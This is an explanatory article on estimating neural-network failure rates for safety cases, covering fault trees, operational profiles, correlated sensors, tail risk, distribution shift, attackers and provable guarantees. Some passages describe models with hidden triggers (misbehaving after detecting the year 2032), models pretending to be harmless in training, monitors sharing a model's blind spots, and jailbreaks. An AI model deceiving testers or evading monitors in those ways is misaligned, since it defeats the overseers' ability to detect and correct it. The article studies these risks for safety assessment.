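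A fault tree then links such causes to the final event. If either of two faults is enough to cause the next event, their probabilities roughly add, and if both must occur, their probabilities multiply, provided the faults are independent. Engineers can also work backwards through the tree, from a tolerable probability of hitting the pipeline to the camera network's highest allowable misclassification rate.

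The tolerable probability has to come from outside the tree. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use. British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they suggest matching the failure rate of human divers and remote operators, but there is little data on that rate, so their example has no numerical target.

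### The partition method

The fault tree needs the probability that the network misclassifies a random input in actual use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, proposed to assemble it from local robustness estimates. They divide the input space into small cells and compute

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. The values Opᵢ make up the operational profile. The method has four steps:

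1. Choose cells so small that the correct label does not change within a cell.
2. Estimate the operational profile from recorded inputs, which need no labels. Each recorded input adds a smooth bump of probability around itself.
3. Estimate λᵢ in each cell by random sampling, or by multi-level splitting if failures are rare.
4. Add up the products and combine the uncertainties.

Step 1 relies on an earlier finding that images with different correct labels in standard datasets are at least 2r apart, where r is three to seven times the usual perturbation radius.

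The following example has only three cells, with invented figures for an underwater camera.

| Conditions | Share of inputs (Opᵢ) | Misclassified (λᵢ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Murky water | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Air bubbles | 1% | 20% | 0.200% |
| **All inputs** | 100% | | **0.254%** |

Bubbles account for 1% of inputs but 79% of failures. If they really make up 3% of inputs, and clear water correspondingly less, the total failure probability rises to 0.65%. An accurate estimate therefore depends on knowing how common the rare, difficult conditions are, which have the fewest recordings.

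If the estimates are independent, the variance of each product is λᵢ²V(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ²V(λᵢ) + V(Opᵢ)V(λᵢ), where V is variance. Suppose only the bubble figures are uncertain, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points for the 1% and 4 points for the 20%. The total then has a standard error of 0.073 points and a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.37%.

The result is a failure rate per input, and converting it to a rate per hour requires care. The camera network in the underwater vehicle can process up to 100 images a second. At that rate, an hour without an error gives 360,000 correct images, which would bound the failure rate at about 1 in 120,000 if the images were independent. But successive images show nearly the same scene. If the hour contained only 200 distinct scenes, the bound would be closer to 1.5%.

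### How well the published estimates hold up

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. They estimated a failure rate λ of 0.49%, while the network's error on test data was 1.80%. On a sparser data set, the estimate was 0.83% and the test error 8.00%. If the test data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, the test error estimates the same quantity as λ, so the nearly tenfold gap on the sparser data is a warning that at least one of the two estimates may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret their lower estimates as a sign that the networks are robust.

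The way Zhao and colleagues label empty cells probably explains part of the gap. When a cell contains no labelled point, they take the network's majority prediction as the correct label, so a cell that the network misclassifies entirely counts as having no errors. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network does worse than guessing in some regions.

The stated uncertainty also looks too small. The 97.5% upper confidence bound is only 0.0008 percentage points above the estimate of 0.49%. Such a narrow margin requires errors in different cells to cancel out, but the bumps used to estimate the operational profile were about 50 cells wide, so neighbouring cells share most of their error. If the profile were 5% too low along the whole decision boundary, the estimate would be off by about 0.024 points, thirty times the margin.

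A grid is impossible for images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of colour values. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each CIFAR-10 image into 16 numbers and estimated the profile in that smaller space, but they tested robustness on full images, for the 23,000 most probable cells. The estimated failure rate was 23.4%, compared with a test error of 8.5%.

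Both numbers can be right, because the larger one includes perturbed images. In the later version by Dong and colleagues, each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image can shift by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 colour steps, with all shifts equally likely. The result predicts failures in use only if a real camera produces similar noise.

Dong and colleagues also replaced the full sum with a random sample of recorded images and weighted each image by its estimated probability. If the recordings already follow the operational profile, this counts the profile twice, because common conditions appear more often in the sample and also get larger weights. In the three-cell example, with cells of equal size, the weights of 90%, 9% and 1% would become about 99%, 1% and 0.01%. The estimate would drop from 0.254% to 0.017%, about one-fifteenth of the correct value. The weights are appropriate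 only if the recordings are spread evenly over the input space.

Even so, a single figure that counts both ordinary errors and errors under noise is useful for comparing training methods. Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate for digits, CIFAR-10 and the underwater vehicle. For a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training cut the detection score from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss of ordinary accuracy can make the system less reliable overall.

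### Two channels that fail together

Suppose the underwater vehicle also has a sonar, and hits a pipeline only if camera and sonar both miss it. The sonar misses 0.1% of objects in clear or murky water, but 50% among bubbles, which scatter sound as well as light. Over all conditions it misses 0.6%. Multiplying this by the camera's 0.254% gives a joint failure rate of 0.0015%, or about 1 in 66,000.

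The true rate is much higher. Even if the two sensors fail independently within each cell, the joint rate is

(0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.001) + (0.09 × 0.005 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1%,

or 1 in 1,000. The simple product is 66 times too low because the same conditions make both sensors unreliable.

Independent development does not remove the problem. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million random inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can test independence at very low failure rates, because observing enough joint failures takes as long as testing the complete system. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a second, different channel almost certainly improves safety, but that it is very hard to show by how much.

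The partition method is a partial remedy, since a tester can measure both channels in the same cells and add up the joint failures. This works only if the cells separate the conditions that make both channels fail from other conditions. If the tester had recorded murky water and bubbles as a single condition, averaging over the two would have hidden the shared weakness.

### Objections from safety engineers

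Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a measured failure rate can support a strong safety claim. They count robustness checks, random testing and attempts by testers to provoke failures among the methods that give "very low confidence", because none relies on understanding how the network works. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that testing alone is never enough when a system needs very high assurance.

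They also distinguish a failure probability from the confidence in it. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, but has no idea how often it fails if that belief is wrong. In the worst case, it would then fail every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as about 5%. To support a claim near one in 10,000, the assessor's doubt must also shrink to about one in 10,000. The usual 95% confidence is therefore far too low for a critical system unless other evidence limits how often the system could fail if the assessor is wrong.

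They also point out that a low failure rate doesn't help if engineers overlook a hazard. By their account, no modern aircraft accident was caused by software failing to meet its specification. The causes lay in the requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. A robustness test of the underwater camera would likewise not detect a hazard that doesn't involve misclassification.

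In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) prefer to add a guard, a simple program that checks the network's output and overrides it when necessary. For example, a vehicle could stop whenever its sonar measures less than five metres to any object, whatever the camera network reports. Engineers can verify such a rule with ordinary methods, though the sonar can still fail. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the aim as "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

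In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety-Critical Systems*, Bensalem and colleagues (2023) criticize current methods for another reason, that they do not deliver the provable guarantees they aim for. The paper proposes a two-step verification method meant to lead to statistical guarantees.

Zhao and colleagues list most of their method's weak points, including the operational profile and the missing labels, and doubt that any equally rigorous method could rely on weaker assumptions. How serious these objections are also depends on the failure rate being claimed. Three hundred independent, representative demands with no failures are enough to bound the failure rate at 1%, the upper end of SIL 2, and a guard can reduce the reliability required of the network. The objections are much harder to answer for a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, because no feasible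 amount of sampling would reveal a wrong assumption.

### Standards for neural networks and safety cases for frontier models

Standards written for neural networks set fewer numerical limits than IEC 61508. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess a network's robustness with formal methods, but leaves the acceptable failure probability to the user. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a network will operate and to give quantified bounds on how well its performance carries over to new data. An applicant still has to connect such a bound to the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, for instance through a guard or a second channel.

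Developers of the most capable language models adopted the term "safety case" more widely in 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex, unplanned behaviour.

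In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection: training the model to behave well, isolating it from outside systems, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring what it does. To include any of these layers in a fault tree, an engineer would need the probability that it fails when needed.

The layers have the same problem as the camera and the sonar. If a model behaves dangerously in one of 10,000 tasks and a monitor misses one dangerous act in 100, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected act in a million tasks. That holds only if the 1% miss rate applies to the acts this model commits. A monitor built from a similar language model may have the same blind spots, and a test on ordinary examples of bad behaviour would not reveal them.

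## When an average over a distribution can stand in for a worst-case guarantee

Safety limits for other engineered systems allow a small risk of failure. Webb et al. and Mangal et al. argue that a small failure probability can also be acceptable in a neural network that faces no attacker.

A measured risk can also be more informative than a failed proof. When a verifier fails to certify an image, the image may have a harmful perturbation nearby, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose. Webb and colleagues compared such a verifier with multi-level splitting on 50 handwritten digits. The share of digits that the verifier certified was a lower bound on the share that were robust, but the size of the gap was unknown. Splitting gave an upper bound on the robust share, which also estimated the share of digits for which harmful perturbations were rarer than a chosen threshold.

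Expected harm makes the argument precise. If a system handles n inputs, fails on each with probability q, and each failure costs c, then

expected harm = n × q × c.

A worst-case guarantee makes the failure probability q zero, but a user who can accept a small loss only needs the expected loss to be small. Suppose a camera sorts a million parcels a year and sends one in 100,000 to the wrong place, at a cost of $5 each. The expected loss is $50 a year, so a proof that the camera never makes a mistake would be worth little.

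Testing measures p, the failure probability on test inputs, rather than q, the failure probability in use. The two can differ greatly, and even an accurate estimate of q may not show who the failures affect or how severe they are.

### Changed inputs

Suppose no set of inputs is more than κ times as likely in use as in testing. The inputs on which the system fails are one such set, so

q ≤ κp.

In the underwater camera example, air bubbles rose from 1% to 3% of inputs and no other condition became more common, so κ = 3. The failure rate could therefore rise from 0.254% to at most 0.762%, and it rose to 0.65%. A tester can allow for such changes by aiming for a lower p. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ in use with κ = 10, the tester has to show a rate of 10⁻⁷ in testing, which takes 30 million failure-free tests instead of 3 million.

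Often the limit κ holds only for familiar situations. If a share u of the inputs in use comes from outside them, the bound becomes

q ≤ κp + u.

With p = 10⁻⁶, κ = 10 and u = 0.1%, the bound is 0.101%, and nearly all of it comes from the unfamiliar inputs. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects the year 2032. If the test inputs contained no sign of that year, the measured p would be 0, but q could reach 100%.

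A useful κ is hard to find for raw images. Suppose the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is Gaussian, and its standard deviation is 1% smaller in use than in testing. The probability density at the unperturbed image is then (1/0.99)³⁰⁷² times as high, or about 26 trillion times. The bound still holds but is useless, even though weaker noise should normally cause fewer errors. A tester can instead compare how often broad conditions such as fog or bubbles occur, but must then assume that the failure rate within each condition stays the same.

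The probability of a rare failure is especially sensitive to changes in the input distribution. With Gaussian noise and a flat decision boundary, increasing the noise's standard deviation by 10% multiplies a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ by about 8, and one of 10⁻¹² by about 80. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to study tiny probabilities, because a shift in the distribution can make the worst behaviour much more likely.

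### Repeated use

The probability of at least one failure in n independent uses is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nq).

If a system fails with probability q = 10⁻⁶ on each use, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses. A much higher q can be acceptable if the system rarely has to act. An emergency shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands, and faces one demand a year for 40 years, has a 0.4% chance of failing in that time.

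Language models are at the other extreme because they can receive billions of queries a day. At that scale, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ means 1,000 failures a day. The rate would have to be below 2.7 × 10⁻¹² for the developer to expect no more than one failure a year.

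Random testing is impractical for a system used on this scale. By the 3/N rule, showing that a system will have at most m expected failures in n uses takes 3n/m tests without a failure. To show that a model will have at most one expected failure a year, the developer would have to test it on three years' worth of queries. Showing that the chance of any failure in a year is at most 1% would take 300 years' worth.

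*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, describes how such a failure could escape notice. A model typically spends more time in use than in training, so catastrophic behaviour that occurs at a constant rate can be too rare to appear in training but still frequent enough to cause a catastrophe later. At a rate of 10⁻⁸ per task, for example, the behaviour would have only a 9.5% chance of appearing in 10 million training tasks, but it would almost certainly occur in a billion uses.

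The chance of any failure in n uses is at most nq, even if the failures are not independent. An average can therefore support a claim of no failures if n(κp + u) is small. For 1,000 uses with κ = 10, p = 10⁻⁷ and u = 10⁻⁶, the chance of any failure is at most 0.2%. Such a small u is hard to justify, because it describes situations that the tests barely covered.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

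Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary. The distance to the nearest failing input may then matter more than how common failing inputs are.

Even a few attackers can dominate the failure rate. If a share a of inputs comes from attackers who succeed with probability s, then

q = (1 − a)p + as.

Suppose the failure rate in testing, p, is 10⁻⁶, one input in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and half of the attacks succeed. The overall failure rate, q, is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, some 50 times p. Robey and colleagues showed with a CIFAR-10 network that a low p does not imply a low attack success rate, s.

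Some attackers only try inputs at random, and the failure probability p is still informative about them. With p = 10⁻⁶, a thousand random attempts have about a 0.1% chance of success, so limiting attempts per user would help. This limit helps much less once somebody has found a failing input, because other people can reuse it. The Alignment Research Center notes that people often find jailbreaks soon after a model's release, and that users may put more resources into the search than the developer's testers did.

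### Groups that an average hides

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 10% of wheelchair users, who make up 0.1% of the people it encounters, and one in a million of everyone else. Its mean failure rate is

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

The detector seems to miss about one person in 10,000 overall, but about one in 10 wheelchair users. If the mean failure rate is p, a group that makes up a fraction g of inputs can have a failure rate as high as p/g. This follows from the bound for a changed input distribution, because restricting the distribution to one group makes each input in that group 1/g times as likely.

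A tester who knows the group can measure it separately. Showing that the detector misses fewer than one wheelchair user in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests with wheelchair users, without a single miss. A random sample of all pedestrians would need about 30 million people to include that many wheelchair users. But separate testing requires a list of groups, and the group with the highest failure rate may be a combination nobody thought to list, such as wheelchair users at dusk in the rain.

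### Severity and shared causes

Counting failures treats them all as equally harmful. Suppose a system makes a minor error once in 10,000 uses, causing 1 unit of harm, and a serious one once in 10 million uses, causing a million units. The serious errors are only 0.1% of all failures, but they cause 99.9% of the expected harm. Halving the total number of failures by removing minor errors would barely reduce the expected harm.

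Webb and colleagues suggest that the input distribution could reflect how harmful different violations are. A tester can draw each input with a probability proportional to its original probability times the harm a failure on it would cause. The expected harm per use is then the average of that harm under the original distribution, multiplied by the failure probability under the new one. If a failure causes 1,000 units of harm in 1% of driving scenes and 1 unit in the rest, about 91% of the tests would use the dangerous scenes.

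An average can stand in for a worst-case guarantee only when the benefits of many uses can offset the losses. In its discussion of tail risk, the Alignment Research Center defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth. By this definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. A society can weigh car accidents against the benefits of millions of trips, but an event that prevents all later uses leaves no future benefits to weigh against it.

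The average also does not show whether failures occur together. Suppose each of 10,000 delivery robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is one a day, whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more robots fail on the same day is about one in 9 million. If the robots all run the same network and share a single weakness, all 10,000 may fail together about once in 27 years. The fleet with the shared weakness has far fewer days with any failure, but emergency services could not cope with 10,000 failures at once.

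Shared causes can also make a calculated failure probability wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸ for the catastrophe, whereas observing one directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if a common cause produces all three conditions once in a billion inputs, the true probability is about a billion times the estimate, and 3 million samples have only a 0.3% chance of including such an input.

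The Alignment Research Center wants to establish independence by analysing the network's structure, but acknowledges that such an analysis can easily go wrong. In one of its examples, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, computes the same function again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that models one layer at a time may treat them as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of agreement.

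### The least favourable noise in a family

One response to uncertainty about the noise is to take the worst result over many possible noise distributions. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* defines a score of this kind. For an input x with correct label y, it is

NPPR(x, y) = the lowest value of Pr over δ from ω [ h(x + δ) = y ] for any ω in the family,

where ω is a noise distribution within the allowed radius. (For the exact minimum to exist, the family must contain the least favourable distribution. Otherwise the score is the limit that the values approach.)

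How strict this score is depends on the family of distributions. For the threshold classifier at x = 0.45, uniform noise from −0.1 to 0.1 leaves the label unchanged 75% of the time. If the family contains uniform noise on every interval at least 0.1 long within this range, the score drops to 50%, which is the result for the interval from 0 to 0.1. If the family contains every distribution on this range, the score is 0%, because one of them always adds 0.06. The score equals worst-case robustness when the family is unrestricted, and otherwise lies between worst-case robustness and the score for any single distribution in the family.

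Nobody can search all noise distributions over thousands of colour values, so the method trains a small network to generate harmful noise:

1. Take an image that the classifier labels correctly, and feed the classifier's internal features for it into the small network.
2. Have the small network output a mixture of a few normal distributions, usually seven, in a space of far fewer dimensions than the image.
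3. Draw random perturbations from the mixture, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image and compress their values to fit within the radius.
4. Adjust the small network to reduce the margin by which the correct class beats its closest rival. The classifier itself does not change.

Choosing one component of the mixture at random is not differentiable, so during training the program uses a weighted blend of the components instead. It then draws fresh noise for the test images and counts how many predictions stay correct. Depending on the version, the noise depends on the image, its label, both or neither.

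The table gives results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Each is a percentage of the predictions for images that the classifier labels correctly without noise.

| Radius | Uniform noise | Learned noise, using image and label | Learned noise, using label only | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 96.77% | 95.57% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 90.98% | 86.51% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 | 97.26% | 76.27% | 64.88% | 0.05% |

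At the largest radius, uniform noise changes fewer than 3% of correct predictions, while the learned noise changes 24% to 35%. This is strong evidence that a model that scores well under uniform noise may not score well under other random noise of the same maximum size.

The learned scores are not lower bounds on robustness, although the paper calls them conservative. Noise that can use both the image and the label can ignore the image, so its true minimum score cannot be higher than the minimum for noise that uses only the label. Yet the measured score is 76.27% with the image and 64.88% without it, so the search with the image stopped at least 11 points above the true minimum. These figures do not match the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives lower scores.

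Other results also suggest that the search stops too early. In a test on a small set of images, the score for a mixture of three distributions fell from 39% after 100 passes through the data to 25% after 500. The main experiments used 50 passes. For ResNet50, the score was 86.81% when the small network used ResNet50's own features but 80.12% when it used ResNet18's. The lower figure is closer to the true minimum, so the main comparison overstates ResNet50's robustness.

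The paper acknowledges that a limited number of normal distributions gives a less conservative score than the ideal definition. Apart from sampling error, each result proves at most that a damaging noise distribution exists. It does not answer the paper's own question, which is how robust the model is at minimum. The experiments also do not show that any real camera produces such noise, since the program designs it to fool one particular classifier. An engineer who knows what noise the equipment can produce could restrict the family of distributions to match, which would make the score easier to interpret.

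### Tail averages as protection against changed inputs

The tail average that Robey and colleagues use in training is also a worst case over a family of distributions. At tolerance ρ, it equals the highest mean loss under any distribution that makes no perturbation more than κ = 1/ρ times as likely as it was originally. In the earlier example with ten equally likely losses and ρ = 20%, each perturbation can become up to five times as likely. The worst such distribution puts 50% of the weight on each of the two largest losses, which gives a mean of 2.75, the same value as before.

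The same calculation over inputs bounds the failure rate of groups that nobody has listed. A tester estimates each input's failure probability and averages the highest 0.1%. No group that makes up at least 0.1% of inputs can have a mean failure rate above this tail average. If every wheelchair user in the earlier example has a 10% chance of being missed, the tail average is 10%. If the detector missed every pedestrian with the same probability of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, the mean would be unchanged but the tail average would be about 0.01%.

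Estimating a tail takes more data than estimating a mean, because only 1,000 of a million inputs fall in the worst 0.1%. The tester also needs many trials per input. With only one pass-or-fail trial each, the tail average is min(p/ρ, 1), where p is the mean failure rate and ρ is the tail fraction, so it contains no more information than the mean. Reweighting doesn't help with inputs that have zero probability in the test distribution, such as signs from 2032.

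### Test distributions broad enough to include a catastrophe

A tester can give M kinds of input equal weight in a mixture and measure the mixture's failure probability p. The failure probability is then at most Mp for each kind and for any other mixture of them. With 100 kinds of input and p = 10⁻⁶, the limit is 10⁻⁴ for any mixture of those kinds that the system meets in use.

In its discussion of distribution shift, the Alignment Research Center considers adding noise to the training inputs. In the limit, every possible input has some probability, so the distribution includes every catastrophic input. But that probability can be tiny, about 10⁻⁹⁴ for each prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The catastrophic inputs in such a distribution may also differ from those that occur in practice.

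A more realistic source of inputs is a red team, a group of testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour. The Alignment Research Center proposes treating the team's whole procedure as a distribution over inputs and estimating the chance that an attempt succeeds, even if none ever does. If that chance is one in a billion, a team that makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly find no harmful behaviour. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ would still be alarming if a harmless model should have a far lower chance.

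This comparison is meant to detect a model that pretends to be harmless during training. Such a model might occasionally mistake a test for real use and act on its real aims. A harmless model would almost never take the same complex action by accident, so even a rough probability estimate could be enough to tell the two apart. The proposed training scheme then uses the estimate to adjust the input distribution to make a catastrophe as likely as possible, and the model to make it as unlikely as possible.

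The scheme depends on estimation methods that do not yet exist for large models. When the Alignment Research Center first described the approach, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling. In 2025 the center reported an algorithm that competes with sampling on a much simpler problem, estimating the size of the region where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap.

The scheme also needs a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, and a more capable model might learn to produce ones that the program misses. Broader distributions may not help if the model's behaviour depends on information the testers lack. For example, the model could fail catastrophically only when the input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that somebody may solve one day. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't construct that input, so an estimate over their distribution may miss the failure.

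### Stronger guarantees also rest on assumptions

Some researchers want to build systems whose safety can be proved from the start. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach as a research area called *guaranteed safety by design*. The area covers both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability, so even this approach does not require worst-case proofs.

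One version of the idea has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. If the world model contains probabilities, the proof gives an average over them. For example, if the model assumes 1% bubbles, a proof that the underwater camera fails on 0.254% of inputs would be correct under that assumption but wrong for a sea with 3% bubbles.

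Engineers can instead leave the share of bubbles open in the world model and require a bound that holds for every value up to 5%, with correspondingly less clear water. The guaranteed failure rate is then 1.05%, four times the original figure, but the guarantee no longer depends on knowing the exact share. Engineers can treat each uncertain quantity this way, using a probability where they have good data and a worst case otherwise.

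Proof is most promising for tasks that people can specify. The Singapore document suggests converting what a network has learned into ordinary code that a program can verify. It notes that a physicist could typically write down how to steer a rocket, but not exactly how they process images to recognise their mother. Most worst-case proofs for image classifiers therefore concern only whether a label stays the same near a given image.

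Such a proof covers only perturbations within the chosen radius. If it covers changes to a CIFAR-10 image of up to 8/255, but the actual noise is uniform up to 9/255, the proof applies to only a fraction of about 10⁻¹⁵⁷ of the perturbations that occur. It may also not cover the change caused by a slight rotation of the camera.

Within its radius, the proof removes several of the difficulties with averages. The noise distribution no longer matters, an attacker who can only perturb the image cannot succeed, and a billion perturbed copies cause no more failures than one. But each proof covers only one image. If 95% of a system's inputs have a proof, that 95% is itself an average over the input distribution. With κ = 2, the share without a proof could double from 5% to 10% in use, and an attacker who can choose the image as well as the perturbation can pick one without a proof.
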